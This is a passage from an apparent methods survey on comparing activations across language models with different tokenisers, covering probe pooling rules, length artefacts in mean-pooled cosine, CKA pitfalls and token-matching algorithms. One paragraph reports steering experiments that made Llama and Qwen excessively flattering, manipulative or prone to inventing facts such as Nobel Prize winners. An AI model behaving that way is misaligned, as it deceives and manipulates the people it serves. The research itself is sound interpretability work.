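The gap was widest in the lower layers, where reading the last fragment was up to eight times as accurate as reading the first for Finnish case, and it narrowed in higher layers. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa attend in both directions, so the first fragment can gradually pick up information about the ending. This can't happen in GPT-2 or Llama, where tokens can't attend to later ones. A probe on the first fragment may still guess the ending from the earlier text, but there is no reason to expect the gap to close in later layers.

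More recent comparisons use whole passages and models that attend only to earlier tokens. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on three models, with probes for 17 properties of English passages, such as an academic tone. The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
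|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

Switching the probe from the last token to the mean moves first place from Llama to Gemma. The two models differ by only about 0.01 in each case, close to the benchmark's margin of error for an average over properties, so the reversal mainly shows that such a ranking is fragile. The averages also hide larger effects, as the best of the 19 rules beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11 on properties of medium difficulty. A probe that reads the first token performs at chance because that token is the start marker, which can't contain anything from the passage.

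*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares three ways of scoring a text in newer models. One, max pooling, applies the probe to every token and keeps the highest score. The AUROCs below combine the paper's last-token results with the differences it reports for the other two methods.

| Property | Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
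| Truth of an answer | last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| | mean | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| | max | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment of a review | last token | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| | mean | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| | max | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

Averaging lowered the scores for truth and slightly raised them for sentiment, although none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does not harm the sentiment scores because sentiment is spread over the whole review. For truth, Gemma scores higher than Llama when the last token is read, but Llama scores almost 0.04 higher than Gemma under max pooling. Part of the loss under max pooling occurs because the probe's direction was learned from last tokens but then used to score all the others.

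### One rule, two tokenisers

Applying the same rule to two models treats them alike only if their tokenisers split words in the same places. The tokenisers of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa split only 58 of Ács and colleagues' 2,800 test words identically. The last fragment was the same string in 44.7% of cases. In the other 55.3%, a last-fragment probe read a different piece of the word in each model.

How much a rule favours one model depends on how often each tokeniser splits words. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time on whole words and 60% of the time on first fragments, in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2. GPT-2's tokeniser splits about twice as many English words as Gemma 2's (23% against 11%), so the probe would score 87% in GPT-2 and 91% in Gemma 2, even though neither model represents words better than the other. The four-point gap is the difference in splitting (12 points) multiplied by the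 accuracy lost on each split word (35 points).

Averaging over a word's tokens gives different weight in each model to the last token, the only one whose activation can reflect the complete word. If GPT-2 splits a Hindi word into eight tokens and Gemma 2 splits it into two, the last token gets an eighth of the weight in GPT-2 and half in Gemma 2. Using a fixed window of tokens causes a similar problem, because the last 16 tokens cover less text in a model with shorter tokens.

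In *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023) trained systems on English to find words that report events, such as "attacked", and tested them on Arabic. They scored the systems with F1, which combines the share of events found with the share of detections that were correct. XLM-RoBERTa's tokeniser splits Arabic event words into 2.0 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for GigaBERT, a model trained only on English and Arabic.

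| Model | Tokens per word | First fragment | Last fragment | Mean | Attention-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 2.0 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 67.9 | 78.1 |
| GigaBERT | 1.3 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 65.7 |

GigaBERT is three points ahead when both systems read the first fragment and eleven points behind when both read the last. The Arabic for "and he attacked" shows why. It is a single written word, and XLM-RoBERTa's tokeniser puts "and" in the first fragment and "he attacked" in the second. In Korean, grammatical endings come last, and reading the first fragment scored 75.9, against 55.4 for the last. Any fixed position will therefore suit some languages better than others.

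These effects are large partly because the systems were trained on English and could not adapt to Arabic. On another dataset, the spread between the best and worst rule was 16.0 points after training on English but only 2.5 after training on Arabic. Researchers who train a separate probe for each model, in the language they test, can expect smaller effects than those in the table, except perhaps when they read first fragments in a model like GPT-2.

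### Mean-pooled cosine similarity rises with length

Researchers also average activations over whole texts and compare the averages by cosine similarity, often to test whether a model represents two languages similarly. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) shows that this score depends on the number of tokens in each text.

The cause is that activations in a transformer tend to point in a common direction, a property called anisotropy. Let $\mu$ be the vector that all tokens share, and treat everything else in a token's activation as independent random noise with average squared length $N$. Averaging $m$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged and reduces the squared length of the noise to $N/m$. With $r = N/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, the ratio of noise energy to shared-direction energy, the squared length of the average is about

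$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{N}{m}=\lVert\mu\rVert^2\left(1+\frac{r}{m}\right)$$

A second, unrelated text of $n$ tokens has the same form. The noise in the two texts is independent, so on average it cancels out of their dot product, which leaves $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{r}{m}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{n}\right)}}$$

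With $r=1$, two 10-token texts score 0.91 and two 20-token texts score 0.95, although the texts in each pair share no content. The next table shows how the score depends on $r$.

| $r$ | 10 and 10 tokens | 10 and 20 tokens | 20 and 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

If one model's tokeniser splits two texts into 10 tokens each and another's splits them into 20 each, the second model will seem to represent the texts as more alike. The formula probably overstates this difference because it treats every token as an independent draw. Two fragments of one word share a context and much of their content, so splitting a word in two adds less than one independent draw.

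Length matters most at intermediate values of $r$. When the shared direction is very strong, $r$ is small and every score is already near 1. In CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, mean-pooled similarity hardly varied with length. Mitra and Kumar attribute this to a weak shared direction and a small $r$, but a weak shared direction makes $r$ large.

### What the regressions show

Mitra and Kumar tested four code models on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they calculated how much more similar the other languages were to Python than to one another, and called this Python proximity. The length ratio, which is the smaller token count divided by the larger, explained 52% to 75% of the variance in Python proximity on its own. Syntax tree depth and the share of tokens in common added at most one percentage point. In Mistral 7B,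 the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in similarity between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German.

When they replaced cosine with linear CKA in CodeLlama 7B, the explained variance fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient for the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. They conclude that Python looks like a hub under cosine and an outlier under CKA.

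The regressions are good evidence that length and mean-pooled cosine vary together, but they don't support that conclusion. A coefficient describes how Python's proximity to the other languages changes across problems as the length ratio changes, not how close Python is to them on average. A change in the coefficient's sign therefore doesn't show that Python has gone from a hub to an outlier.

Mitra and Kumar argue that Python's short token sequences inflate its similarity to other languages. This also conflicts with the formula, which gives shorter texts lower expected scores. With $r=1$, a 10-token Python solution would score 0.93 against a 20-token Java solution, while Java and Go solutions of 20 tokens each would score 0.95. Correcting for length should therefore make Python look closer to the others.

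The length ratio is also a poor test of the formula, because the formula depends on both lengths, not just their ratio. A pair of 10-token texts has the same ratio as a pair of 20-token texts. Regressing on $1/m+1/n$ would test the formula more directly.

### Problems with CKA as the replacement

Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling leave linear CKA unchanged, but other invertible linear maps can change it. For example, stretching a single dimension a hundredfold can change the score a great deal because that dimension then dominates the similarities between items. Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA partly because they mistakenly believe that no invertible linear map can change it.

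Standard CKA removes the shared vector $\mu$ because it first subtracts each column's mean. Mitra and Kumar's printed formula doesn't include this step, and they describe the score as sensitive to translation, which suggests that they didn't centre the activations. Without centring, a strong shared direction can push the score towards 1 even for unrelated texts.

Mitra and Kumar's scores are also difficult to interpret because a pair of sentences needed only three matched tokens to be included. To match positions between languages, they used only tokens that appear in both texts. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and three random vectors in that many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular and equal in length, so any two such sets have nearly the same pattern of similarities. For $n$ matched tokens with independent random activations in $d$ dimensions, linear CKA is about $d/(d+n)$,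 which is 0.9993 for three tokens. Mitra and Kumar report averages of 0.9997 for English with French and with German, and interpret them as strong convergence between the languages.

Real activations aren't spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, so their baseline could be lower. But a few dominant dimensions can also produce a score near 1. If one matched token, such as a start marker, has a far larger activation than the others, both tables show one outlier and a tight cluster, whatever the sentences mean. Something like this may be happening in the results for code, where average CKA between Python and the other languages was 0.65 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama 13B, a surprisingly large gap for two sizes of one model family. A researcher can check by scoring unrelated texts that share the same tokens. If these also score near 1, a high score is not evidence of shared meaning.

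Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, kept cosine similarity and dealt with its two problems separately. Randomly paired programs had an average cosine of at least 0.74 at every layer of their three code models, so they subtracted the average activation from each text's activation. A programming language's similarity to English problem descriptions also correlated with the average length of its programs, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.96 at some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. They therefore used only texts of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the spread in average length between languages from sixfold to 1.6-fold.

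Both steps are necessary. Centring removes $\mu$, so unrelated texts should score about zero at any length. But if two texts share some content, the derivation above applies again with the content's vector in place of $\mu$, so longer texts still score higher. Texts matched by character count can still differ in token count, so anyone comparing tokenisers should check both. After both corrections, Diera and colleagues found no single central programming language, but Python and Ruby were still among the closest to English, so length doesn't fully explain that closeness.

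### Do earlier studies depend on this measure?

The studies behind several well-known results mostly used methods other than mean-pooled cosine similarity, although Mitra and Kumar claim that the results depend on it. These results include evidence that language models "think in English" and that code models route other languages through Python.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, read only the last token of each prompt. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which word it would predict there. In translations into Chinese, the middle layers of Llama 2 gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one, and later layers reversed this. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also used the logit lens and ran experiments that altered activations.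 In their main analysis, they used cosine similarity only to compare the vectors they added to steer the model. They list differences in token counts between languages as a limitation.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used cosines between averaged activations, with more weight on later positions. Their score counts how often a program is closer to its own translation than to any other program, so a shared direction that raises every cosine equally doesn't affect it, although differences in length still might. They found that C# aligned best with the other languages and Python worst, the opposite of what we would expect if Python were a hub.

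The fourth citation best matches *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025), which did use cosine similarity between mean-pooled activations. The study used it to find the layers where programs that do the same thing look most alike, roughly layers 8 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each program has the same number of tokens at every layer, so length alone can't produce a peak in the middle layers. But the strength of the shared direction can vary between layers, and the study did not centre the activations in this comparison.

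The length artefact is therefore a good reason to distrust uncorrected comparisons of mean-pooled cosine, but it doesn't overturn these findings about English or Python.

### A default rule and a sensitivity check

When a word is split into fragments, the last fragment's activation is the best default in models that attend only to earlier tokens, because activations at earlier fragments can't reflect the whole word. The researcher should read it after the layers in which the model combines the fragments.

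For whole texts, one option is to average the activations at the last token of each word. Each word then counts once, and every model contributes the same number of vectors for a given text. A plain average over tokens gives a word split into four tokens four times the weight of a word left whole. Averaging by word doesn't remove the effect of length when texts have different numbers of words, so cosine comparisons still need centring and length matching.

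If the probe reads only the end of a text, the text should end on the same word for every model. Sadeghi and Becker ensured this by cutting at word boundaries when they made shortened versions of the neutral sentences they used to map one model's activations onto another's.

The researcher should choose the main rule before seeing the results and then repeat the analysis with the others. If model A beats model B under both last-fragment and attention-weighted reading, their ranking doesn't depend on reading one fixed position. If A leads only under first-fragment or mean reading, the likely cause is that B's tokeniser splits more words. An attention-weighted probe may score higher just because it is more flexible. In Ács and colleagues' experiments, it had about 77,000 trainable parameters, while probes using the simpler rules had about 40,000.

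### Control probes for token count and token identity

Even with a good reading rule, a probe can succeed by using information that comes directly from the tokeniser. Two control probes, which don't use the model's activations, measure how well that information alone predicts the label.

The first receives only the number of tokens in the word or text. Suppose half the test nouns are plural, and a tokeniser splits 60% of the plurals and 20% of the singulars. Guessing "plural" for every split noun and "singular" for the rest would be right 70% of the time. With a second tokeniser that splits 30% and 10%, the same strategy would be right 60% of the time. The model with the first tokeniser could therefore have a ten-point advantage from tokenisation alone. For some properties, Agarwal's benchmark avoids this problem by pairing passages whose lengths differ by no more than 25 tokens. Texts that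 match under one tokeniser may not match under another, so the control needs a separate run for each model.

The second control receives only the ID of the token that the main probe reads. Suppose the task is to recognise verbs ending in "ing", half the test words have this ending, and no test word appeared in the probe's training data. If model A's tokeniser always makes "ing" a separate token, the control can score 100%. If model B's tokeniser keeps each verb whole, its control was not trained on the test words' IDs and scores 50%. If the main probe then scored 95% in both models, B's score would be good evidence that its activations represent the ending, but A's score could come from the token's ID alone.

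The control should use the token's ID, not the model's input embedding. An embedding contains what the model learned about the token in training, so a probe can use it to recognise whole verbs it was not trained on. For mean-pooled texts, the equivalent control uses the set of tokens in each text. Diera and colleagues did something similar by measuring how many tokens each programming language shared with the English descriptions. Java shared the most but was among the furthest from English in the models' activations, so shared tokens could not explain the ranking.

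A paper should report both controls next to the main result for each model. Subtracting a control's score from the main probe's is only a rough correction, because the two may classify the same words correctly for different reasons. Testing the main probe on items where the controls fail is more informative. Such items include verbs that end in "ing" but have no separate "ing" token, and singular and plural nouns with the same number of tokens.

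## Matching activations between two models

Before computing CKA or learning a map from one model to another, a researcher has to pair activations that represent the same text. Pairing tokens by position works only until the two tokenisers split the text differently. With start tokens left out, this would happen in "In 1989 the wall fell" if Llama 3 kept "198" as one token and the other model's tokeniser split it.

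| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | In | space | 198 | 9 | the | wall | fell | | |
| Qwen 3 | In | space | 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | the | wall | fell |

From position 5 onwards, every pair joins unrelated pieces of text. The pair at position 4 is also mismatched. Both models have the token "9" there, but it is the last digit of the year in Llama and the second digit in Qwen.

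Chan and colleagues cut their sequences to 128 tokens. Cutting both sequences here to seven tokens gives tables of equal size, but it pairs Llama's "fell" with Qwen's "the" and discards Qwen's "wall" and "fell".

The size of this problem depends on the tokenisers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, measured how often two tokenisers put the same token at the same position. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 matched at 92.5% of positions, but Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 matched at only 23%. The second figure may be too low, because Gemma's vocabulary represents a leading space with a different character from Qwen's, so comparing the raw entries would count " the" as two different tokens.

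### A greedy text-matching algorithm

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, match activations by comparing the text that the tokens stand for. Their algorithm moves through both token sequences at once:

1. Skip any token that is only whitespace or a special marker.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two texts are the same, save the two activations as a pair and move both models on by one token.
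3. If the texts differ, add the next token to whichever text is shorter, and compare again.
4. When the texts match, save the activation at the last token of each stretch and continue from there.
5. If the end arrives without a match, keep the pairs found so far and abandon the rest of the text.

In their example, model A keeps "1989" whole and model B splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm first compares "1989" with "198". Model B's text is shorter, so the algorithm adds "9" to it, and the texts match. It then pairs model A's activation at "1989" with model B's at "9" and discards the one at "198".

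The algorithm stops at the first match it finds, which may be partway through a word or number. For Llama 3 and Qwen 3 in the table above, it pairs Llama's "198" with Qwen's "8", then "9" with "9".

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts drawn from web pages and chatbot conversations. Its success rate was 99.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 99.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason.

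| | Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that failed, of 1,000 | 8 | 9 |
| Chatbot conversations | 7 | 7 |
| Texts in English only | 6 | 5 |
| Any special characters | 6 | 8 |
| Curly or other non-standard quotation marks | 3 | 6 |
| Emoji | 1 | 4 |
| Code | 3 | not given |
| Box-drawing characters | 2 | not given |
| Mathematical or logical symbols | 2 | not given |

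Jiralerspong and Bricken think the second pair had more trouble with emoji because its tokenisers handle multi-byte characters differently, although four failures against one is a small difference.

These rates count texts, not tokens, so they don't measure how many activations the algorithm discarded in texts that it aligned successfully. The losses are also not random, because a single unmatched character makes the algorithm discard everything after it, and such characters are most common in chats and code. These losses hardly affect a study with 100 million pairs, but a study that compares how models process emoji or code could lose much of its evidence. Both tests also used fairly similar tokenisers, and neither included GPT-2 or Gemma.

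### Do matched activations hold the same content?

A successful match shows only that two stretches of tokens spell the same text. In an early layer, model B may not yet have combined "198" with "9", so its activation at "9" may represent little more than a final digit. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the last token of each stretch "with the hope" that its activation would reflect the whole stretch. They also took activations from the middle layers, where a model is more likely to have finished combining the tokens.

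They tested content separately, by moving behaviour from one model to the other. They first trained a crosscoder on the matched pairs. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activations of two models with one dictionary of features, where each feature has a separate vector for each model. Theirs had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model alone and the remaining 90% shared.

They then took three steering vectors from Llama, one each for flattery, malice and making things up. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. For each vector, they found the ten shared features whose Llama vectors pointed most nearly the same way, and averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighting closer matches more heavily. They rescaled the result to the original length and added it to Qwen's activations.

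Qwen's behaviour changed in much the same way as Llama's. The flattery vector made both models excessively agreeable, and the vector for making things up led both to invent Nobel Prize winners. The malice vector made Llama nihilistic but Qwen manipulative. The original vectors' highest cosine similarity with any Llama dictionary feature was 0.38, so they were not simply copies of those features.

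This is good evidence that many of the pairs were meaningful, because a dictionary trained on unrelated pairs could not have learned which Qwen vector goes with which Llama vector. But the evidence is limited to example responses for three traits, with no comparison against vectors built from random features. The test also doesn't check individual pairs. If a tenth of them were wrong, the dictionary might still learn the right correspondence from the rest, so this does not show that the activations for "1989" match.

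Jiralerspong and Bricken built the crosscoder to find features that only one model has. They found one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. To check that a feature was exclusive, they fitted a separate linear map between the models and judged whether the feature still had its effect when transferred to the other model. They also fitted this map to paired activations, so poorly matched pairs would make it less accurate and make features look more exclusive than they are. Bad matching is unlikely to produce a feature as specific as support for a political party, but it could contribute to the many other features that they found to be exclusive but that reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour.

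In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the matching algorithm to four models at once: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, each with one to two billion parameters. A stretch ends only when all four models' tokens spell the same text. They trained a shared dictionary on the matched activations and selected 128 features separately for each model at each matched token. On average, 59 of these features were the same across all four models. Part of this overlap comes from the training, which rewarded features that could reconstruct the other models' activations.

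The features agreed more in meaning than in function. Scores for how clearly a description fitted a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for what the feature responds to and what it does to the output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. Two models can therefore have matching activations for a piece of text and still use them differently.

### Offsets, shared boundaries and words

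Most tokeniser software can report where each token starts and ends in the original text. Matching tokens by these offsets avoids turning them back into text. Matching rules differ in what they do when the two models' token boundaries disagree. For example, GPT-2 splits the misspelt Turkish word "saatdeki" into "sa", "at", "d" and "eki", while Gemma 2 splits it into "saat", "de" and "ki".

| Rule | Pairs (GPT-2 token, then Gemma 2 token) |
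|---|---|
| Same position | sa–saat, at–de, d–ki |
| Next token end | sa–saat, at–saat, d–de, eki–ki |
| Shared boundaries | at–saat, eki–ki |
| Whole word | eki–ki |

Gorbett and Jana used the second rule, which pairs each token in one model with the token in the other that ends at the same point or at the next point after it. Every token gets a partner, but the partner's model may have processed more of the text. For example, when GPT-2 has processed only "sa", Gemma has already processed "saat". Swapping the two models also changes the pairs, since Gemma's "de" is then paired with GPT-2's "eki".

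The third rule keeps only the boundaries that both tokenisers share. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), which describes a way to give a trained model a new tokeniser, divides the text at every such boundary. If one tokeniser splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula" and the other into "form" and "ula", the shared boundaries are after "form" and after "ula". At each of these points, both models have processed the same text. Such a division always exists, but in the worst case it is a single segment covering the whole input.

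The greedy algorithm normally finds the same boundaries, apart from the whitespace it skips, but offsets have an advantage when matching fails. *CSD* (2026) uses them to train a small model on the predictions of a larger one with a different tokeniser. It looks for a point where a token starts in both models, then adds tokens until both reach a shared end. If it can't match a range, it marks only that range as invalid, so the rest of a conversation can still be used when one odd quotation mark causes a mismatch.

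*CSD* counts characters, but a byte-level token can end partway through a character, as can happen in Chinese. That boundary has no character position, and the software may report the same span for both tokens that share the character. Counting bytes solves this, provided both counts refer to the same bytes, which is another reason to normalise accented characters before tokenising.

Word-level matching produces fewer pairs, but each one is a unit that a linguist would recognise. *ABLE* (2026) applies it to attribution scores, which estimate how much each token contributed to a model's output. It divides each token's score equally among its characters, then adds up the character scores between one space and the next. This works because the sum of the scores is meaningful. The sum of activations isn't, so the researcher must instead use one token's activation or an average across the word's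 tokens. Either choice has the same consequences for split words as pooling. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* rejects word matching because tokenisers' different rules make consistent word boundaries hard to guarantee.

Which activations to pair depends on the claim. For a claim about words, the best pairs come from the ends of words, if both tokenisers have a boundary there. Shared boundaries inside words are useful for fitting a map or a dictionary, which needs many pairs, but they add many fragments with no meaning of their own.

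### Shuffled baselines

A CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated pairs would score. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, provide this comparison for an extreme case, using small models that each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies and training text. For all 36 pairings of nine languages, they gave each model the same sentences in its own language. They used a word-alignment program to match words that were translations of each other, and averaged the activations of each word's tokens.

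For the baseline, they kept one model's rows in order and put the other's in a single random order, which they used at every layer. The activations are therefore the same in both conditions, and only the pairing differs. These are the averages for the last layer:

| Items compared | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Sentences, plain average of tokens | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Sentences, more weight on later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |

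Comparing raw scores across rows of this table would be misleading because their baselines differ. The word score of 0.36 is lower than the sentence scores, but it is twelve times its baseline, while the sentence scores are between four and five times theirs. The baselines probably differ because the texts contain many more words than sentences, and CKA for unrelated items falls as the number of items grows.

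Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two conditions isolates the correspondence in meaning. This is a little too strong, because shuffling also breaks the match in length and frequency. Long sentences usually have long translations, and common words usually have common translations. Shuffling is also a weak check on token alignment, because pairs that are all off by one token could still beat a random order by a wide margin.

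Someone comparing GPT-2 with Gemma should add stricter baselines. One shuffles only among words with similar frequency and the same number of tokens in each model. Another shifts every row by one word. If the score hardly falls, it reflects the topic or the surrounding sentence and carries little information about individual words.

A high CKA score has limits even when it exceeds a good baseline. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that a few high-variance directions can dominate CKA and that wider and deeper models can inflate it. They therefore added two tests of content. In the first, they fitted a rotation from one model's sentence activations to another's and used it to look up translations of new sentences. This found the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

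The second was activation patching between models. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation at the last token of a country's name, rotated it and put it into another model that was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. In German, this made the first country's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own activation and about half for random vectors. Across five languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. The researchers counted any increase in the answer's probability as a success, even if another answer remained more likely, although they describe this as flipping the prediction. They also chose the layers that gave the best results for each language. Still, this is more direct evidence than CKA that paired activations carry the same information, and the method works across different tokenisers.

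A failed transfer can also mislead. Gorbett and Jana fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Maps from Qwen's last layer to Llama's gave 70% accuracy, but maps between middle layers gave 0%, so Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are linearly compatible only at the end. But their test sent each mapped activation straight to the receiving model's output step, skipping its remaining layers. Llama's own middle-layer activations would probably do badly on this test too. Gorbett and Jana also report an error near 10⁻¹² for the middle-layer maps on the training pairs. A linear map is very unlikely to fit 1.55 million pairs so closely, and the figure more likely measures how accurately the software solved the equations. Zhou and colleagues let the receiving model's later layers process the patched activations, which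 makes theirs a fairer test of earlier layers.

### The first position

The start of a text needs separate treatment, even when the strings match. Llama 3 normally adds a start token and Qwen does not, so the first word of a plain text is the first token only in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, especially at the first position. Their matching algorithm skips Llama's start token, so it would pair an outlier in Qwen with an ordinary activation in Llama.

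A single outlier can change CKA a great deal. Suppose two models have identical activation vectors for 100 tokens, and the vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The models' CKA score is 1, but if the first vector becomes ten times as long in only one model, the score falls to 0.20. An outlier that both models share, such as a start marker, can raise the score.

Jiralerspong and Bricken left out any activation whose norm was more than twice its batch's median. In a CKA comparison, the researcher would have to remove the whole pair, since deleting a row from only one table would misalign the rows below it. The researcher should also report how many pairs were removed, because a norm limit may remove more tokens of some kinds than of others. A simpler precaution is to put the same short sentence before every text in both models and discard its activations, so that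 the words under study never come first.

Overall scale is a separate problem. Ognev and colleagues found no extreme outliers at the depth they studied, but the median length of an activation differed between their four models by three orders of magnitude. This difference doesn't affect CKA, which ignores uniform scaling, but it does affect methods that add the models' contributions together. When they used all four models jointly to select dictionary features without correcting for scale, Gemma had 93% of the influence. After they gave each model's contribution the same length, each had about a quarter.

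### Comparing relations within each model

A researcher can avoid matching tokens between two models by first comparing words within each model. For example, 100 words form 4,950 pairs. The researcher calculates how similar the words in each pair are in GPT-2, does the same in Gemma, and correlates the two lists of similarities. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "treaty" in both models, the correlation rises. The researcher only needs to find the same 100 words in each model, however many tokens each word has. CKA compares relations in much the same way, so it can use the same word list.

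The tokeniser can still affect the similarities between words. If verbs share a final "ing" token in only one of the models, they may look more alike in that model for that reason alone. To check for this, the researcher can list which pairs of words share a token in each model and test whether sharing a token predicts the similarities.

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare relations between parts of a model instead of between words. They recorded activations at eleven points in every layer and calculated CKA between every pair of these points within the same model. The rows of the activation matrices always match, because every part of a model receives the same tokens. They then placed the parts along a single axis, so that parts with similar relations to the rest of the model lay close together, and compared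 the axes of two models.

They applied this to six base models and to versions of them trained to reason. The overall pattern was similar within each pair, and the largest differences were in a run of neighbouring layers. Copying the weights of those layers from the reasoning model into a third version, trained to follow instructions, raised its accuracy on 87 maths problems by 3.2 percentage points on average. The differences in relations therefore seem to be somewhat connected to what the models can do.

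Both models in each comparison came from the same family, so the study does not show that the method works across tokenisers. The method's last step also needs the same parts in both models, and GPT-2 and Gemma have different numbers of layers. The layers that stood out changed when Lee and colleagues used different maths problems, so the relations depend on the input. Splitting words differently could also change the relations, since a model that uses more tokens has more rows for incomplete words. Using one row per word in both models would reduce this problem.

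### Differences that remain after matching

Even when "1989" is matched perfectly, the two models have processed it differently. Comparing only the layers after model B has combined the digits removes one difference, but model B has still done more computation on the year and produced an intermediate activation that the comparison omits.

The models may also be predicting different next tokens, such as " em" in one and " empowers" in the other. The last layers prepare that prediction, so their activations can differ even where both models have processed the same text and assign the same probabilities to each continuation of it.

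Training on different tokens can also change the layer at which a representation forms. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared models trained on English and one other language, using tokenisers that each had about 64,000 entries divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. It measured how reliably the activations for an English sentence matched those for its translation. For German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, five- and two-language tokenisers. Chinese scores, however, fell when the tokeniser went from five languages to two. Some of the German shift could be a measurement effect, because German sentences probably have fewer tokens when German gets more of the vocabulary. But if part of it is in the weights, two models could represent the same sentence at different depths even after a researcher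 has matched every word correctly.

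## Controlling segmentation through the choice of stimuli

Matching activations cannot undo differences in how two models' tokenisers split the text. Researchers can instead control for these differences by using only words that every tokeniser splits the same way, giving one model several segmentations of the same string, or adjusting the results for token count. None of these methods requires training a language model, but they address only the measurement effect, not the training effect.

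### Words that every tokeniser leaves whole

The strictest filter keeps only words that are a single token in every model. Each model then has one activation for the word, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between fragments or combine them. The researcher has to check the word exactly as it appears in the sentence, since a vocabulary may contain it with a leading space but not without one.

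A looser filter keeps words that every model splits into tokens at the same boundaries. Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 split the Turkish word "saatteki" identically, so it passes for those three, but it fails if GPT-2 is included. The misspelling "saatdeki" fails even for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, which both use three tokens but place the boundaries differently. Comparisons using words that pass can still mislead, because models differ in how many layers they take to combine the same tokens.

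Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used the single-token filter as a check when testing whether models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. They ran English words through Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and several text-embedding models, in groups of 500 from more to less common. For each pair of models, they measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. This overlap fell steadily as words became rarer.

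Tokenisers split rare words more often, which could have caused this trend. But the trend persisted when Bangachev and colleagues used only words that were one token in every model, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation. They report this check only for the ten-neighbour score, although they also ran the main analysis with seven other measures, including CKA. The check also tests only the trend, so it doesn't show how much splitting affects the level of agreement.

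Their finding also reveals a problem with the filter. If models agree more about common words, a filter that favours common words will raise agreement even if splitting has no effect. Filtering also leaves a smaller sample, which can raise the nearest-neighbour score. Two unrelated models would share about 2% of each word's ten nearest neighbours in a sample of 500 words, but 10% in a sample of 100. The filtered words therefore need a comparison sample of the same size and with similar word frequencies.

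### How filtering changes the sample

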